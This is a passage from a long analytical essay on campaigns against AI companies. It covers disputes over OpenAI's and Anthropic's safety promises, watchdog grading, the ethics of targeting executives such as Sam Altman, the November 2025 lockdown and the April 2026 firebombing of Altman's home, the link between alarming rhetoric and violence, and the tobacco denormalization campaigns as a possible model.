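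There is strong evidence that OpenAI denied the team computing power it needed, though most of it comes from anonymous sources. The evidence that OpenAI broke the pledge as written is weaker, because the pledge also covered other teams and its four years are not yet over. But OpenAI is responsible for the ambiguous wording, and only it has the figures. It could settle the dispute by publishing how much computing power it has used for this research since 2023. Until it does, campaigners have good reason to assume that the number is embarrassingly low.

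### Anthropic's disappearing pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorts models into safety levels and requires stricter precautions at each higher level. The company promised to pause training or delay releasing new models whenever it could build them but could not yet follow the required safety procedures. Many people in the AI safety movement regarded this as the most serious promise any AI company had made.

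Anthropic then loosened it in stages. The October 2024 version allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor was creating serious danger without equivalent precautions, so long as Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the American government to regulate. In May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the company narrowed a security requirement so that its defences no longer had to stop certain employees with access to the systems that handle its models. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, complained that Anthropic had weakened the requirement quietly and just before it would have applied.

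The biggest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped the promise to pause unilaterally from the third version of the policy. The company replaced it with a public roadmap of safety goals, regular risk reports and recommendations for the whole industry. It would still consider a delay if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, argued that stopping while competitors raced ahead would not help anyone.

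Anthropic is not known to have carried on when its policy required it to pause. The policy always allowed for amendment, and Anthropic announced this amendment and gave its reasons. The best candidate for an outright breach is a smaller promise, made in 2023, to define its fourth safety level by the time it reached the third. When Anthropic applied third-level precautions to Claude Opus 4, it had described some of the abilities that would trigger the fourth level but had not fully specified the safeguards. By then it had dropped that promise too, and it said it was applying the third-level safeguards as a precaution, to a model that might not need them.

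Still, a promise to pause is most valuable when competitors are racing ahead, because that is when a company will be most tempted to keep going. If the company can withdraw the promise at that point, it was closer to a statement of intent. Anthropic also had more than two years in which the promise could attract staff and goodwill. Jordan's honest hypocrites admitted their failings as they preached, so Anthropic may not be forgiven as fully as they were.

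Anthropic also remains a signatory to the Seoul commitments. Under paragraph IV, companies promise in the extreme case "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below their own thresholds. The promise has no exception for careless rivals. Anthropic could point to the sentence that allows approaches to evolve, but if that sentence allows it to drop the pause, it could allow it to drop almost anything. It is therefore accurate to say that Anthropic abandoned its promise to pause, but it would have broken that promise only if a pause had been due and it had not paused.

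### Who keeps the record

Few people will compare two versions of a safety policy themselves, so campaigners depend on a few small organisations that do. The Midas Project, an American nonprofit, tracks changes to companies' policies and has graded companies on whether they published the safety frameworks they promised in Seoul. In June 2025, it and the Tech Oversight Project released "The OpenAI Files", which makes the case against OpenAI but does not grade it. Fortune (2025) described it as a collection of concerns about the company's governance, leadership and safety culture, drawn from legal documents, press coverage and insiders' accounts.

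OpenAI, during its litigation with Elon Musk, later subpoenaed the Midas Project. The company said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind some of its critics. The Midas Project denied taking his money and accused OpenAI of trying to intimidate it.

AI Lab Watch, a website by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, scored companies on what he thought they should be doing, such as testing for dangerous capabilities and protecting models from theft. A company could lose points for not doing something it had never promised to do. The AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause, works in a similar way. The institute's staff gather evidence on several dozen indicators, and outside experts award the grades. In July 2025, Anthropic came top with a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C-, while xAI and Meta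 each got a D. No company got above a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. Google DeepMind objected that the index left out some of its safety work.

That objection has some merit, because outsiders can grade only what they can see. A company that does careful work in secret will get a poor mark, and one that is good at publishing its work may get a better mark than it deserves. The marks also depend on which questions are asked. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) scored sixteen companies on their 2023 promises. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, against an average of just over half, although "The OpenAI Files" gives a much less favourable picture of the company.

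### Does punishing broken promises lead to fewer promises?

Critics of these campaigns, including some who worry about extinction, object that an accusation of hypocrisy can only hurt a company that has promised something. If campaigners shame only the companies that break promises, companies will learn to promise less, or to make promises too vague to be held to.

The choice of Google makes the objection look stronger. By the time the lawmakers' letter appeared, Google had published a fairly detailed account of Gemini 2.5 Pro, while xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, which it had released in July. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI's British branch, told TIME that the group had focused on Google because it was nearby (DeepMind is based in London). But xAI had signed the Seoul commitments too, so campaigners could have made the same charge against it with better evidence.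 Other companies could draw a bad lesson from seeing Google accused despite being more open than xAI, but the fault lies in the campaigners' choice of target.

Experiments on ordinary companies give some support to the fear that companies will make vaguer promises. In *Corporate Hypocrisy* (2009), Wagner, Lutz and Weitz found that people thought a company more hypocritical if it announced its principles before its bad behaviour came to light rather than afterwards. When the announcement came first, a more abstract statement made the company seem less hypocritical. A company that cared only about its image would therefore have reason to promise late and say little. Something similar may be happening with climate targets. In a 2022 survey by the consultancy South Pole, nearly a quarter of companies with science-based targets did not plan to publicise them, although fear of accusations is only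 one possible reason.

AI companies' promises have become weaker. In April 2025, OpenAI revised the framework it uses to judge dangerous models. Kahn and Nolan reported that the company would now consider releasing a model with a "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one. Nolan (2025) noted in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* that OpenAI also published no safety report for GPT-4.1, on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model". In a transparency report held by the OECD, Google wrote that it "may use additional external evaluators" if it needs their expertise, which does not commit it to doing so.

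These changes are poor evidence that accusations led the companies to loosen their policies. OpenAI and Anthropic both cited competitors as a reason, and neither seems to have blamed its critics. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute, whom Nolan and Kahn interviewed, also attributed falling safety standards to the pressure to be first.

In one case, the promises also became vaguer. At the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, four leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of them had not given the British institute the agreed access by late April 2024. They faced little punishment, and a month later the Seoul text asked them only to consider such evaluations "as appropriate". One case can't settle the matter, but campaigners would expect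 this result if companies that get away with breaking a promise stop taking the next one seriously.

Companies don't seem to have been afraid to sign, either. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined the original sixteen by February 2025, well after the reports about OpenAI's pledge. This counts against the objection but gives campaigners little encouragement, since companies may have kept signing because they expected no consequences.

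Suppose a promise earns a company $5 million in goodwill and would cost $8 million to keep. If breaking it costs only $2 million in bad publicity, the company will make the promise and break it. If campaigners raise that cost to $10 million, the company won't make the promise. That means one fewer promise, but the company would have broken it, and governments might have relied on it.

In the example, companies know in advance how hard a promise will be to keep, but Anthropic could not have known in 2023 how fast its rivals would move by 2026. A severe penalty would also deter companies from making promises they mean to keep but aren't sure they can, which would be a real loss. Half-kept promises have some value too, since the public learned more from Google's late report than it would have from no report.

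Campaigners can reduce this loss by treating a late report as less serious than a missing one, and by criticising companies that make no promises as harshly as those that break them. The indexes already do something like this by giving low grades to companies that publish nothing. A law can go further. Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so they can no longer avoid the charge by promising nothing.

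Companies can still word their frameworks vaguely. In February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking this law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards to apply only to models that could also act on their own for long periods. The dispute was again over what a company's wording meant, but this time California's attorney general could take it to court.

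## What changes when the accused is a person and not a company?

Many more people have heard Sam Altman talk about the end of the world than will ever read a company's safety framework. A campaigner who accuses Altman instead of OpenAI can quote him and skip the argument over the framework's wording. This makes the accusation easier to understand, but it also gives an angry listener a person to target, who has a home and a family.

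### Alinsky's rule

Saul Alinsky, a community organiser from Chicago, ended his list of tactics in *Rules for Radicals* (1971) with "Pick the target, freeze it, personalize it, polarize it." He thought organisers could not stir up enough hostility towards a corporation, which has no soul, or a city hall, which is only a building. He admired the union leader John L. Lewis, whose organisers in the 1930s attacked the president of General Motors by name and did not name the company.

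Alinsky used "freeze" to mean that organisers should not let the target shift the blame to others. He expected targets to ask why organisers had singled them out when others were guilty too. He admitted that this objection often had some merit, but advised organisers to ignore it for the time being.

For Alinsky, to polarise was to act as though one's own side were entirely right. But he also wanted organisers to remember privately that the real difference might be only 10 per cent when they came to negotiate. This is the hardest part of his advice for AI campaigners to follow. His organisers usually wanted things like jobs or better housing, and expected to go on living in the same city as the man they had attacked. Someone who has told a crowd that Altman is about to kill their children will find it hard to propose a compromise later.

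### Why name an executive?

The public can picture a person more easily than a company. Gil (2026), in *Elon Musk and Sam Altman Get Roasted in New 'Artificial' Trailer*, described the trailer for a Luca Guadagnino film in which Andrew Garfield gives an unflattering portrayal of Altman. In one shot he holds an enormous pair of scissors at a ribbon-cutting. No protest group could buy publicity like that, and an abstract cause such as competitive pressure is unlikely to be the subject of a comedy. But being seen as an individual can also help the accused, as it seems to have done in the Israeli experiments on first names.

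A person also makes decisions, although some executives have much more freedom to do so than others. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so nobody there can overrule him. Altman answers to a board, which has dismissed him once. If campaigners assigned blame according to power, they would spend more of their time on Zuckerberg. Nolan (2026), in *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise*, suggested that Altman may be targeted for being the industry's most visible face, since OpenAI is the only AI company many people can name. Fame is a poor measure of guilt, though it is a sensible reason to choose a target under Alinsky's rule.

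The best reason to name an executive is that campaigners can use his own statements against him. In February 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In a 2023 interview, Dario Amodei put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent. Elon Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, then announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

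Stop AI treats such remarks as admissions. Outside OpenAI in February 2025, Sam Kirchner accused the company of building something "that they admit could kill us all", KQED reported. Executives continue to make these remarks. In September 2026, Altman warned of AI's dangers at the United Nations and asked for democratic oversight, according to Hernández (2026) in *Sam Altman pide supervisión democrática ante los riesgos de la IA*.

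The case against Musk is probably the strongest of these, because he asked everybody to stop and then did the opposite. Altman's blog post shows what he believed in 2015, but he could say he founded OpenAI because of that belief. His speech at the United Nations is even less of a confession, since he was asking for the kind of supervision campaigners want. Short quotations can also mislead. A headline from October 2026 on Fortune's *Sam Altman* page had him telling the world to accept some "bad things" happening with AI. Those two words could cover anything from a data leak to a massacre, and a campaigner should find out what he meant before putting them on a placard.

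### The subpoena on stage

Stop AI's defence team tried to get Altman to repeat his warnings under oath. On 3 November 2025, an investigator from the Public Defender's Office served him with a subpoena while he was on stage at the Sydney Goldstein Theater in San Francisco with Steve Kerr, coach of the Golden State Warriors basketball team. Guido Reichstadter said the blockades had made this possible, and told KQED that Altman would now have to testify "to the fact that he is consciously endangering the existence of humanity".

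Being served with a subpoena on stage briefly made Altman look like the defendant, although a subpoena does not accuse anyone and the protesters were the ones facing charges. Serving it was also much safer than a blockade, since the investigator had a lawful document to deliver and then left. Altman does not appear to have testified when the case reached a jury.

### Would a different chief executive do anything else?

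The main objection to blaming executives is that the race would continue without them. A chief executive who slowed down alone would lose customers, staff and investors to rivals, and his board might replace him with someone willing to move faster. On this view, a campaign against Altman focuses on one man's morals and distracts people from the rules that would bind every company.

In November 2023, OpenAI came close to testing whether replacing its chief executive would change what the company did. Its board fired Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid, and soon appointed Emmett Shear, who had publicly argued for drastically slowing AI development. Shear lasted about three days. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them, and Altman was back within five days of his dismissal. Guadagnino's film is about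 this episode.

Altman's firing supports the structural objection in one way, because a chief executive who favoured caution had no chance to practise it when the staff and Microsoft would have carried on elsewhere. But 700 people threatened to resign over Altman, which suggests that not just anybody could have replaced him. Many of them also stood to lose money if a planned share sale fell through, so it's hard to know how much of their loyalty was to him.

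Campaigners have another reason to be careful, which is that distrust of particular AI leaders has helped create competing companies. In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Musk distrusted Demis Hassabis and feared what would happen if DeepMind won. They founded OpenAI partly to keep the technology out of the wrong hands, and several of its researchers later left to found Anthropic after losing confidence in OpenAI's leaders. A campaign that persuades people that Altman is uniquely dangerous may send talent and money to his rivals, which would not reduce the danger if they are dangerous too.

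Campaigners can reply that a race consists of decisions, since somebody approves each training run and each release. Leaders have also halted races before. In 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and scientists largely did so until a conference agreed on safety rules the following year, though they had much less money at stake than AI companies do. But when Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to join him, the Americans kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in 1987.

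Whether personal blame can help depends on what each executive would do if his rivals stopped. Suppose there are two companies, and the outcomes are worth these invented amounts to one of them.

| What happens | Value to the company | Value if racing alone would disgrace its chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| It races while the rival stops | 4 | 2 |
| Both stop | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| It stops while the rival races | 0 | 0 |

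In the middle column, the company does better by racing whatever its rival does, because 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. This is the prisoner's dilemma that the industry complains about. Disgrace changes one number, and the company would then rather stop if it expects the rival to stop. A public promise to stop from the rival therefore becomes worth having.

But the disgrace has to threaten both chief executives. If the public would condemn only Altman, his rival would race whatever Altman did, and Altman would do better to race too. Alinsky's advice to freeze a single target therefore suits this problem badly. It would be much better to make the same demand of every chief executive, as Michaël Trazzi does, though the companies would still need a way to check that everyone had stopped.

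### The lockdown of November 2025

On 21 November 2025, OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to shelter in place. According to Goldman, callers had told police that Kirchner was threatening to go to several of the company's offices and "murder people". He had failed to appear in court that day in a case over the blockades, and a judge had issued a warrant for his arrest.

Stop AI posted the next day that Kirchner had assaulted a fellow member. The group said his actions and statements made its members fear he might get a weapon and use it on employees of AI companies. Goldman identified the victim of the alleged assault as Matthew Hall, one of the group's leaders, and reported that Kirchner had suggested abandoning nonviolence during the dispute. Levy reported in *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins* that Hall was serving as interim leader and described Stop AI as a nonviolent group. Kirchner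 posted that he no longer had anything to do with the group. In April 2026 he was still missing, and nobody appears to have carried out an attack of the kind the callers described.

### The attack on Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house and set an exterior gate on fire. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, about an hour later outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly tried to smash the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down.

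The San Francisco District Attorney's *Texas Man Charged with Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026) alleges that the defendant travelled from Texas with a gun, a knife, ammunition and a list of targets, intending to kill OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and anyone else in the house. Prosecutors quoted in Rodríguez's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) said he was carrying a document with the names and addresses of AI executives. Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) reported that court documents also attribute to him writings about "our impending extinction".

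The man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home faces state and federal charges. The state charges include two counts of attempted murder and several of arson or attempted arson. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2026) adds attempted destruction of property and possession of an unregistered firearm, which under federal law includes firebombs. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May, according to the Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*.

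His public defender, Diamond Ward, called the case "a property crime at best" in Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). She later said he had been suffering from acute psychosis. Courthouse News reported that Judge Kenneth Wine accepted that he might be seriously mentally ill but kept him in custody to protect the public. A judge then set 19 August for the preliminary hearing, at which prosecutors must show enough evidence for a trial. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have reported the outcome of that hearing or a verdict in either case.

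Other details remain unclear. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that in June police were looking for a possible accomplice, a young woman who had phoned Moreno-Gama's hotel to ask for a late checkout. That call is weak evidence of a conspiracy. Two days after the firebombing, somebody fired a gun near Altman's property. Police arrested two people, but Nolan wrote that it was unclear whether the shot had anything to do with Altman.

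### How much did the campaigns have to do with it?

PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack and said Moreno-Gama had never been a member. He had joined PauseAI's public chat server two years earlier and posted 34 messages. PauseAI said none contained an explicit call to violence. In December 2025, he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act", which could be a plea to phone a member of Congress or a call to violence.

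His contact with Stop AI was shorter and more worrying. He introduced himself on its forum and asked whether talking about violence would get him banned. The group says he got a firm "yes" and never posted again.

These links are weak. Anyone could join either forum, and Holly Elmore told Goldman that his involvement in PauseAI went no further. Kirchner is much more awkward for Stop AI, because he co-founded the group and spoke through its bullhorn. But he seems to have left after a quarrel in which the others refused to give up nonviolence.

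Altman responded to the attack with a blog post. He shared a photograph of his family, hoping it might deter the next attacker, and wrote that he had underestimated the power of words. He accepted that much criticism of the industry came from sincere concern, but complained about a recent article, apparently the New Yorker investigation. Il Post's *Di Sam Altman non si fida nemmeno chi ci lavora assieme* (2026) summarizes that investigation as portraying him as a chronic liar.

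The article is unlikely to have caused the attack. It appeared that same week, and according to Maxwell, Moreno-Gama had already checked into a San Francisco hotel on 6 April. If the prosecutors are right about what he had packed, he had made up his mind before he left Texas.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticised both groups, blamed the attack on years of talk about extinction. She told Goldman that apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalise "young, anxious followers, looking for purpose" even when it doesn't call for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing groups that want regulation with people who want to destroy technology by force, and said that ignoring the first group's worries can breed resentment. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, thought the attack made nonviolent organising more important,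 because it gives frightened people something else to do.

GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, found online sympathy for the attacker, including a suggestion that "this should be a nightly occurrence". It warned that some online communities may come to see controversial chief executives as legitimate targets.

### Does frightening language cause violence?

Researchers have studied violent and dehumanising language much more than they have studied warnings about technology. In experiments published in 2014, the political scientist Nathan Kalmoe gave Americans political messages with or without mild violent metaphors, such as "fighting" for a cause. The metaphors raised support for political violence among people with aggressive personalities, especially young adults, but not among people in general. A speaker could therefore wrongly conclude from a crowd's peaceful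 reaction that her words are harmless, even if they make a few people in it more supportive of violence.

Critics often ask campaigners not to dehumanise executives. That is decent advice, but it may miss the greater danger. Rai, Valdesolo and Graham found in 2017 that dehumanising victims made people more willing to hurt them for gain, such as money, but not more willing to hurt them because they seemed to deserve it. Someone who wants to punish a wrongdoer wants him to understand why, and so has to think of him as human. An accusation that Altman knowingly gambles with children's lives doesn't dehumanise him at all. It makes him seem to deserve punishment. (These experiments measured attitudes, and very few people who approve of violence commit any.)

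Susan Benesch, who founded the Dangerous Speech Project, has pointed out that speakers who incite massacres often persuade their audience that another group is about to destroy them, so that killing feels like self-defence. Warnings about AI also describe a mortal threat, and villain framing attaches that threat to particular people. Inciters usually invent the threat, whereas the threat from AI may be real. If it is, that is a very good reason to issue a warning, but the warning could still lead someone to attack the people it names.

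We can't tell from the firebombing how much rhetoric matters. Suppose talk of extinction doubles the expected number of attacks on AI executives, from one every two years to one a year. The probability of exactly one attack in a year would then be about 37 per cent with the rhetoric and 30 per cent without it. One attack would barely help us tell the two situations apart, even if the attacker had written about extinction. And if the firebomber was psychotic, he might have fixed on some other fear had he not heard talk of extinction.

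People also attack homes over different complaints. Four days before the firebombing, someone fired 13 bullets at the house of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and reportedly left a note reading "No Data Centers". The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* cautions that two incidents do not establish a unified movement. Other researchers see more of a pattern. Lubrano (2026), in *War Against Technology*, described anti-technology extremism as consolidating into a driver of terrorism. The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026) connected the most extreme online rhetoric with attacks on individuals blamed for AI and data centres.

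Naming people may affect whom a violent person attacks more than whether he attacks anyone. A man who believes that "the race" will kill him has no obvious target until someone is named. But obscure people can be attacked too. *Beyond Misuse* cites Theodore Kaczynski's 17-year mail-bomb campaign against computer scientists, geneticists and airline executives, few of whom the public had heard of.

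If apocalyptic language is dangerous, the executives have used plenty of it. Nolan found it hard to think of another consumer product whose makers had so consistently warned that it might destroy civilisation. Abrams, in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, wants everyone to base the discussion on facts instead of fear, and quotes Amodei's call for a sober approach. That is easier to ask of people who think the danger is remote. Someone who sincerely puts the chance of extinction at 20 per cent can't be expected to keep quiet about it, only to avoid presenting extinction as certain.

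### Condemning someone without inviting force

A campaigner who says that Altman's company has never published how much computing power it spent on safety is criticizing conduct, and he could answer by giving the figure. If she says that he has no right to gamble with other people's lives, she is condemning him morally. Politicians hear condemnation at least as harsh every week, and a movement that believed in the danger could hardly avoid such condemnation.

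Stop AI's charge of "attempted murder" suggests that force would be justified, whether or not the speaker means it, because most people think it acceptable to use force to stop a murder. Reichstadter came close to the same argument when he chained OpenAI's doors. He spoke of "an imminent threat to our lives" and a right to protect them, much like a legal plea of self-defence. He also specified "nonviolent direct action", and his argument relies heavily on the word "nonviolent" to rule out force.

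A campaigner who uses such language should therefore explain why violence would be wrong. It could kill a guard or a child, and people who want the public to decide about AI can't also claim the right to decide by throwing a firebomb. It also wouldn't work, because the company would appoint somebody else and the race would go on. This last reason is the structural objection again, so campaigners who insist that everything depends on one man's choices give up one of their best arguments against attacking him.

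### Rules about violence, homes and families

PauseAI rules out violence and lawbreaking, vets its volunteers, and tightly controls its messages. Stop AI's promise of nonviolence covers "both actions and statements". Including statements makes the standard more demanding, and it's hard to reconcile with talk of attempted murder.

The commitments that the two groups described to Goldman do not mention homes or families. A ban on violence would not stop twenty people from standing quietly outside an executive's house every evening. American towns can forbid this. In *Frisby v. Schultz* (1988), the Supreme Court upheld a Wisconsin town's ban on picketing targeted at a particular home. The town had passed the ban after opponents of abortion gathered outside a doctor's house.

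The animal rights movement shows why a separate rule for individuals is worth having. Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty, a campaign against a British company that tested products on animals, publicised the home addresses of people connected with the company. In 2001, masked attackers beat its managing director outside his house. Given the list that Moreno-Gama allegedly carried, AI campaigners have good reason to promise never to publish an address, protest at a home or mention an executive's children. They would give up little by promising this, because the decisions they object to are made at the office.

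Weiss-Blatt's complaint is about warnings of doom, which the rules also leave out. She pointed to a 2024 documentary in which Elmore urges activists to grasp how soon extinction could come. "She's never advocating violence, but is raising the stakes about doom," Weiss-Blatt said. A rule against violence wouldn't cover such warnings, and a group that exists to warn people can't ban them. But it can require speakers to be honest about uncertainty and to tell frightened listeners what they can lawfully do next.

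A ban determines whom a group excludes, but not what the group should do about him afterwards. Stop AI gave Moreno-Gama the right answer when he asked about violence, and he went quiet for several months. A moderator who gets that question again should probably also ask why the person wants to know, and tell someone if the reply is alarming.

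## Can AI companies be made disreputable as tobacco companies were?

Campaigners can try to make a whole industry disreputable without going near anyone's home, and the usual model is the campaign against tobacco companies. When Meta lost two court cases about harm to young users in early 2026, plaintiffs and politicians called it social media's "big tobacco" moment, according to *AI’s ‘Big Tobacco’ Moment Is Coming* (2026). The article's title suggests that AI companies could be next.

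The Non-Smokers' Rights Association's *Tobacco Industry Denormalization* (2004), which Garfield Mahood wrote for Canadian campaigners, describes how cigarette makers had worked for decades to look like any other business. They sponsored arts and sports events, put executives on hospital boards and paid for university courses in business ethics. Tobacco industry denormalization meant undoing this by showing the public how differently cigarette makers behaved from legitimate companies. Mahood wanted to keep it separate from efforts to make smoking itself unacceptable, because the industry could portray those as attacks on its customers.

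### How cigarette makers lost their good name

Campaigners found their best material in the tobacco companies' own files. In 1963, Addison Yeaman, the chief lawyer at Brown & Williamson, wrote privately that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". In 1994, the heads of seven tobacco companies, including Brown & Williamson, swore to a committee of Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Within weeks, someone anonymously sent thousands of pages of Brown & Williamson's papers to a professor in California. American states then sued and forced the industry to release millions more pages.

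Advertisers used this history to give teenagers someone to be angry at. Telling a 15-year-old that smoking is dangerous may make it more attractive. Florida's "truth" campaign, which began in 1998 with a budget of $25 million, instead told teenagers that the industry was manipulating them, which made refusing a cigarette an act of rebellion.

The American Legacy Foundation launched a national version in 2000, with money from a legal settlement between tobacco companies and 46 states. According to CrimeSolutions, a US government site that rates prevention programmes, the campaign's best-known advertisement, "Body Bags", showed young people piling 1,200 body bags outside a major tobacco company's headquarters, one for each American whom tobacco killed in a day.

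The companies had anticipated such campaigns, and the settlement barred the foundation from spending the money on "vilification" of any person or company. In one radio advertisement, a dog walker phoned the cigarette maker Lorillard and offered to sell it dog urine, since urine and cigarettes both contain urea. Lorillard took the foundation to court, and in 2006 Delaware's Supreme Court decided that the advertisements did not amount to vilification. The National Cancer Institute's *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Influence Tobacco Control Media* (2020) lists settlement restrictions, lawsuits, lobbying and the diversion of campaign funds among the industry's ways of weakening such campaigns. This reaction shows that the companies were worried. Some researchers take it as proof that the strategy threatened the industry, though the companies could have been wrong.

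Other institutions then cut their ties. The European Union banned tobacco sponsorship of international events from 2005. PLoS Medicine's *A New Policy on Tobacco Papers* (2010) announced that the journal would no longer consider research funded even partly by a tobacco company. Under Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, governments must protect health policy from the industry's interests. The article's guidelines advise officials to deal with tobacco companies only to the extent strictly necessary to regulate them.

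### What happened to teenage smoking

Slater, in *Media Campaigns and Tobacco Control*, reports that in the first year of Florida's campaign the share of middle school students who smoked fell from 18.5 to 15 per cent, and the share of high school students from 27.4 to 25.2 per cent. Cigarette prices were also rising, and Slater notes that the studies comparing Florida with other states did not appear to control for them. The evaluators replied that smoking had fallen too much for prices to be the explanation.

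Florida later ended the campaign, which gave researchers another way to test it. *Changes in Youth Cigarette Use Following the Dismantling of an Antitobacco Media Campaign* (Dietz, Westphal and colleagues, 2010) compared six telephone surveys from the campaign years with two from afterwards, each of about 1,800 people aged 12 to 17. Smoking was still falling in 2004, but by 2006 it had risen significantly among those aged 16 or over. One would expect this rise if the advertisements had been working, although other things may also have changed in Florida by then.

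The best evidence comes from the national campaign, whose advertisements ran on cable channels that many more households watched in some places than in others. Farrelly and colleagues (2005) estimated how much of the campaign had reached each of 210 television markets and compared this with smoking rates in a national survey of roughly 50,000 students a year from 1997 to 2002. After controlling for cigarette prices, state spending on tobacco control, and students' backgrounds, they found that students in markets with more of the advertising were less likely to smoke.

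The share of students who smoked fell from 25.3 per cent in 1999 to 18.0 per cent in 2002. Farrelly and colleagues estimated that without the campaign it would have fallen only to 19.6 per cent. The campaign therefore accounted for 22 per cent of the fall, or about 300,000 fewer young smokers. That is a very good result for a set of advertisements, but the other 78 per cent had other causes. For example, tobacco companies had raised the price of a pack by 45 cents in one day in November 1998 to help pay for the settlement.

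Slater was concerned that the evaluators had close ties to the campaign, and two of the five worked for the foundation that ran it. But he found the study more persuasive than earlier ones because it didn't rely on teenagers' memories. Teenagers who dislike smoking may be better at remembering advertisements against it.

In a second study, from 2009, Farrelly and colleagues followed 8,904 young people over several years. They found that the risk of starting to smoke was 20 per cent lower for every 10,000 rating points of exposure, or about 100 viewings per person.

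*Exploring How Exposure to Truth and State-Sponsored Anti-Tobacco Media Campaigns Affect Smoking* (Colston, Xie and colleagues, 2021) found no such effect among slightly older people. The study followed 7,502 people who had never smoked by about age 18. One or two years later, those from areas with more "truth" and state advertising were no less likely to have started. Colston and colleagues suggest that the campaigns' effect did not last, or that television ratings became a poor measure of exposure once teenagers had moved online.

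### Was it the accusation that worked?

These studies measure exposure to "truth" advertisements, which combined an accusation with other content. "Body Bags" identified the culprit by showing the company's headquarters and represented the dead with 1,200 body bags. If it put teenagers off smoking, nobody can say whether the accusation or the death toll caused the effect.

Experiments can separate the two, and their results are much less encouraging for accusers. Slater describes one in which Cornelia Pechmann and Ellen Thomas Reibling showed anti-smoking advertisements to 1,667 students in California schools. Advertisements about how smokers endanger other people reduced students' intention to smoke, but those about the industry's marketing and profits were not reliably more effective than advertisements unrelated to smoking. In another experiment, with 2,194 participants, true stories of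 people harmed by smoking cut the intention to smoke by 35 per cent, while attacks on the industry again had no significant effect.

Malone, Grundy and Bero (2012), who reviewed 60 articles on tobacco industry denormalization, thought such experiments too brief to be a fair test. In one trial, only 34 per cent of participants could identify what the anti-industry advertisements were about. Californian teenagers had also seen attacks on the industry for years and may have been bored with them. These are good reasons not to dismiss the accusation. But campaigners against AI catastrophe cannot make the kind of advertisement that did best in the second experiment, because they have no true stories of people such a catastrophe has harmed.

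Hammond, Fong and colleagues (2006), in *Tobacco Denormalization and Industry Beliefs Among Smokers from Four Countries*, surveyed 9,058 adult smokers in Canada, the United States, Britain and Australia, and reached about three quarters of them again some eight months later. The third of smokers with the strongest beliefs against the industry had 1.92 times the odds of intending to quit compared with the third with the weakest. Feeling that other people disapproved of smoking was more strongly associated with intending to quit, with odds 2.6 times as high.

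Anti-industry beliefs in the first survey did not predict who had stopped smoking by the second, but feeling disapproval did. Smokers whose opinion of the industry had worsened between the surveys were more likely to have quit, but they may have turned against the companies after quitting. More than three quarters of the smokers said tobacco companies could not be trusted to tell the truth, yet they were still buying from them. People may well keep using AI despite distrusting the companies that make it, since even protesters outside OpenAI used it regularly.

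Malone, Grundy and Bero concluded that the evidence for denormalization was robust, which seems a little generous. Of the 56 studies they found, 37 surveyed people at one point in time or surveyed different people each time, and only four followed the same people over time. The foundation behind the national "truth" campaign had paid for at least 12 evaluations of it. The reviewers also had to leave out California's programme, the first to attack the industry heavily, because its published evaluations did not separate that message from the rest.

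The anti-industry message probably did reduce smoking, on top of higher prices and smoking bans, but nobody knows how much of the 22 per cent was due to it. Almost all this research is about whether people smoke. AI campaigners mainly want a law or an agreement to pause, and there is much less evidence that denormalization produces those. The review cites a survey in which smokers who thought about the companies' conduct were more likely to support regulating them, but they may have disliked the industry for other reasons.

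### Exxon knew

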